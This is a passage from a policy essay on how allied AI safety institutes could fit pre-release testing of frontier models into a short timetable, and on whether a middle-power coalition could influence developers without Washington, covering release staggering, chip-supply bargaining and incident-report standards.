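The testing period is long enough if the institutes prepare. At the pace of GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, one copy of a similar range would allow six full attempts in 12 days, and seven copies would allow 42. If the allies got the model a week after the Americans, they could still complete 28 attempts by day 15 with seven copies. If they got it three weeks after the Americans, the summary would already be finished.

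A disagreement would be harder to fit into the schedule. If the British testers report a 60 percent success rate and the Canadians report 40, the Canadians could try again with the British tools. But the five days set aside for the summary allow only 14 more attempts on seven copies, too few to distinguish 40 percent from 60 reliably. Because the dispute could otherwise last until day 30, the governments should agree beforehand to report both figures and prepare for the higher one.

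Patching would probably take longest. The PHP flaw that researchers found in August had no fix until late October, and most exposed American services were still unpatched a week after it became public. Nine days would be enough for the easiest repairs. For the rest, the summary could advise operators to disconnect or restrict vulnerable systems without describing the flaw. If the NSA omitted any mention of the flaw, the allies would not know they needed to take these precautions.

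If the developer may release the model on day 30 whether or not the review is finished, no government can block the release by working slowly, but an understaffed institute may run out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds this weakness in a proposal for compulsory CAISI tests. Developers could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so the requirement's strength would depend on CAISI's capacity to keep up.

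No timetable can rule out a last-minute veto, since the United States would keep its export-control powers. Mengesha suggests making a veto more awkward by having governments and companies file dated plans in advance, stating what they would do in particular situations. If the United States had filed a plan to allow such a model with extra safeguards, it would have to explain why it was now banning the model.

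### Could a coalition do without Washington?

Supporters of a middle-power coalition think developers might welcome one. BetaKit attended a meeting in Ottawa in June on condition that it not identify the speakers. One policy advocate there said that on a recent trip to California, people working at frontier developers had said they wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate" because they did not trust the American government to act in good faith. This account is second-hand and anonymous, but Anthropic and OpenAI did sign the Paris Declaration without the United States. An adviser at the meeting was more pessimistic, saying that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development.

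Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* makes the fullest case against the idea. He argues that a developer that finds a foreign rule too burdensome can get the American government to fight it. He also thinks foreign rules spread best when officials work them out quietly before politicians take an interest, as happened with the EU's privacy law, and that AI now gets far too much attention for that. He would rather middle powers focus on defending themselves against misuse.

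In a hypothetical case, the coalition's countries provide 30 percent of a developer's revenue, and each model sells for six months before its successor arrives. Staying out of those markets would cost the developer 30 percent of the model's revenue. Waiting a month for tests would cost at most one month's sales there, or 5 percent of the model's revenue, so the developer would probably submit the model.

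But the developer would have little reason to delay release elsewhere. For example, it could release the model in the United States on 1 March and in the coalition's countries on 1 April, after the tests. For that month, criminals with American accounts could use the model against European hospitals that could not yet buy it. A coalition can therefore make a developer submit to tests, but the tests may finish after criminals already have access to the model.

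Developers are probably more likely to adopt a rule everywhere when treating countries differently is expensive. Building separate versions of a model's training or safeguards costs more than building one, so a developer may well apply a change to either worldwide. Release dates and customer lists are much easier to vary by country. Anthropic, for example, already sells Fable 5.1 abroad while restricting Mythos 5.1 to American organisations.

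Without American access, a coalition's institutes could still test open-weight models and anything already on sale, compare methods, and warn one another about what they found, so the claim that they would have "nothing to test" is too strong. But they would lack the unreleased models that matter most for early warning. If Washington ordered a developer not to submit such a model, the developer would have to choose between two governments, and its own could usually punish it more severely.

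Allies could try to bargain with their supply of advanced chips. Forethought describes a deal in which they keep supplying the United States and receive access to frontier AI in return. Forethought recognises that the United States might abandon the deal once it no longer needed its allies, and raises the idea of kill switches that would let the allies destroy American data centres if that happened. Congress is very unlikely to accept that. Leicht thinks that using the chip supply to stop AI development would be economically suicidal for the countries that tried it. Threatening to do so would not be credible in a dispute over a few weeks of testing.

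The coalition could also build its own models. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes that middle powers pool the cost, but they would start well behind. The United States and China released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, compared with 13 from the rest of the world. Leicht favours a joint effort and puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, according to Tom Reed, who interviewed him. That is $125 billion a year, roughly 1,500 times what Britain spends on UK AISI. A jointly built model would give the allies something to test and trade, but it would not be ready in time for the next few American models.

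A coalition has a better chance of setting the rules for incident reports. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Britain is considering a law requiring reports of serious incidents, and the Call's signatories want governments to share such reports. A developer that has to report to Washington would probably prefer to use one form for every government. If the coalition designed a good form first, developers might use it in the United States too.
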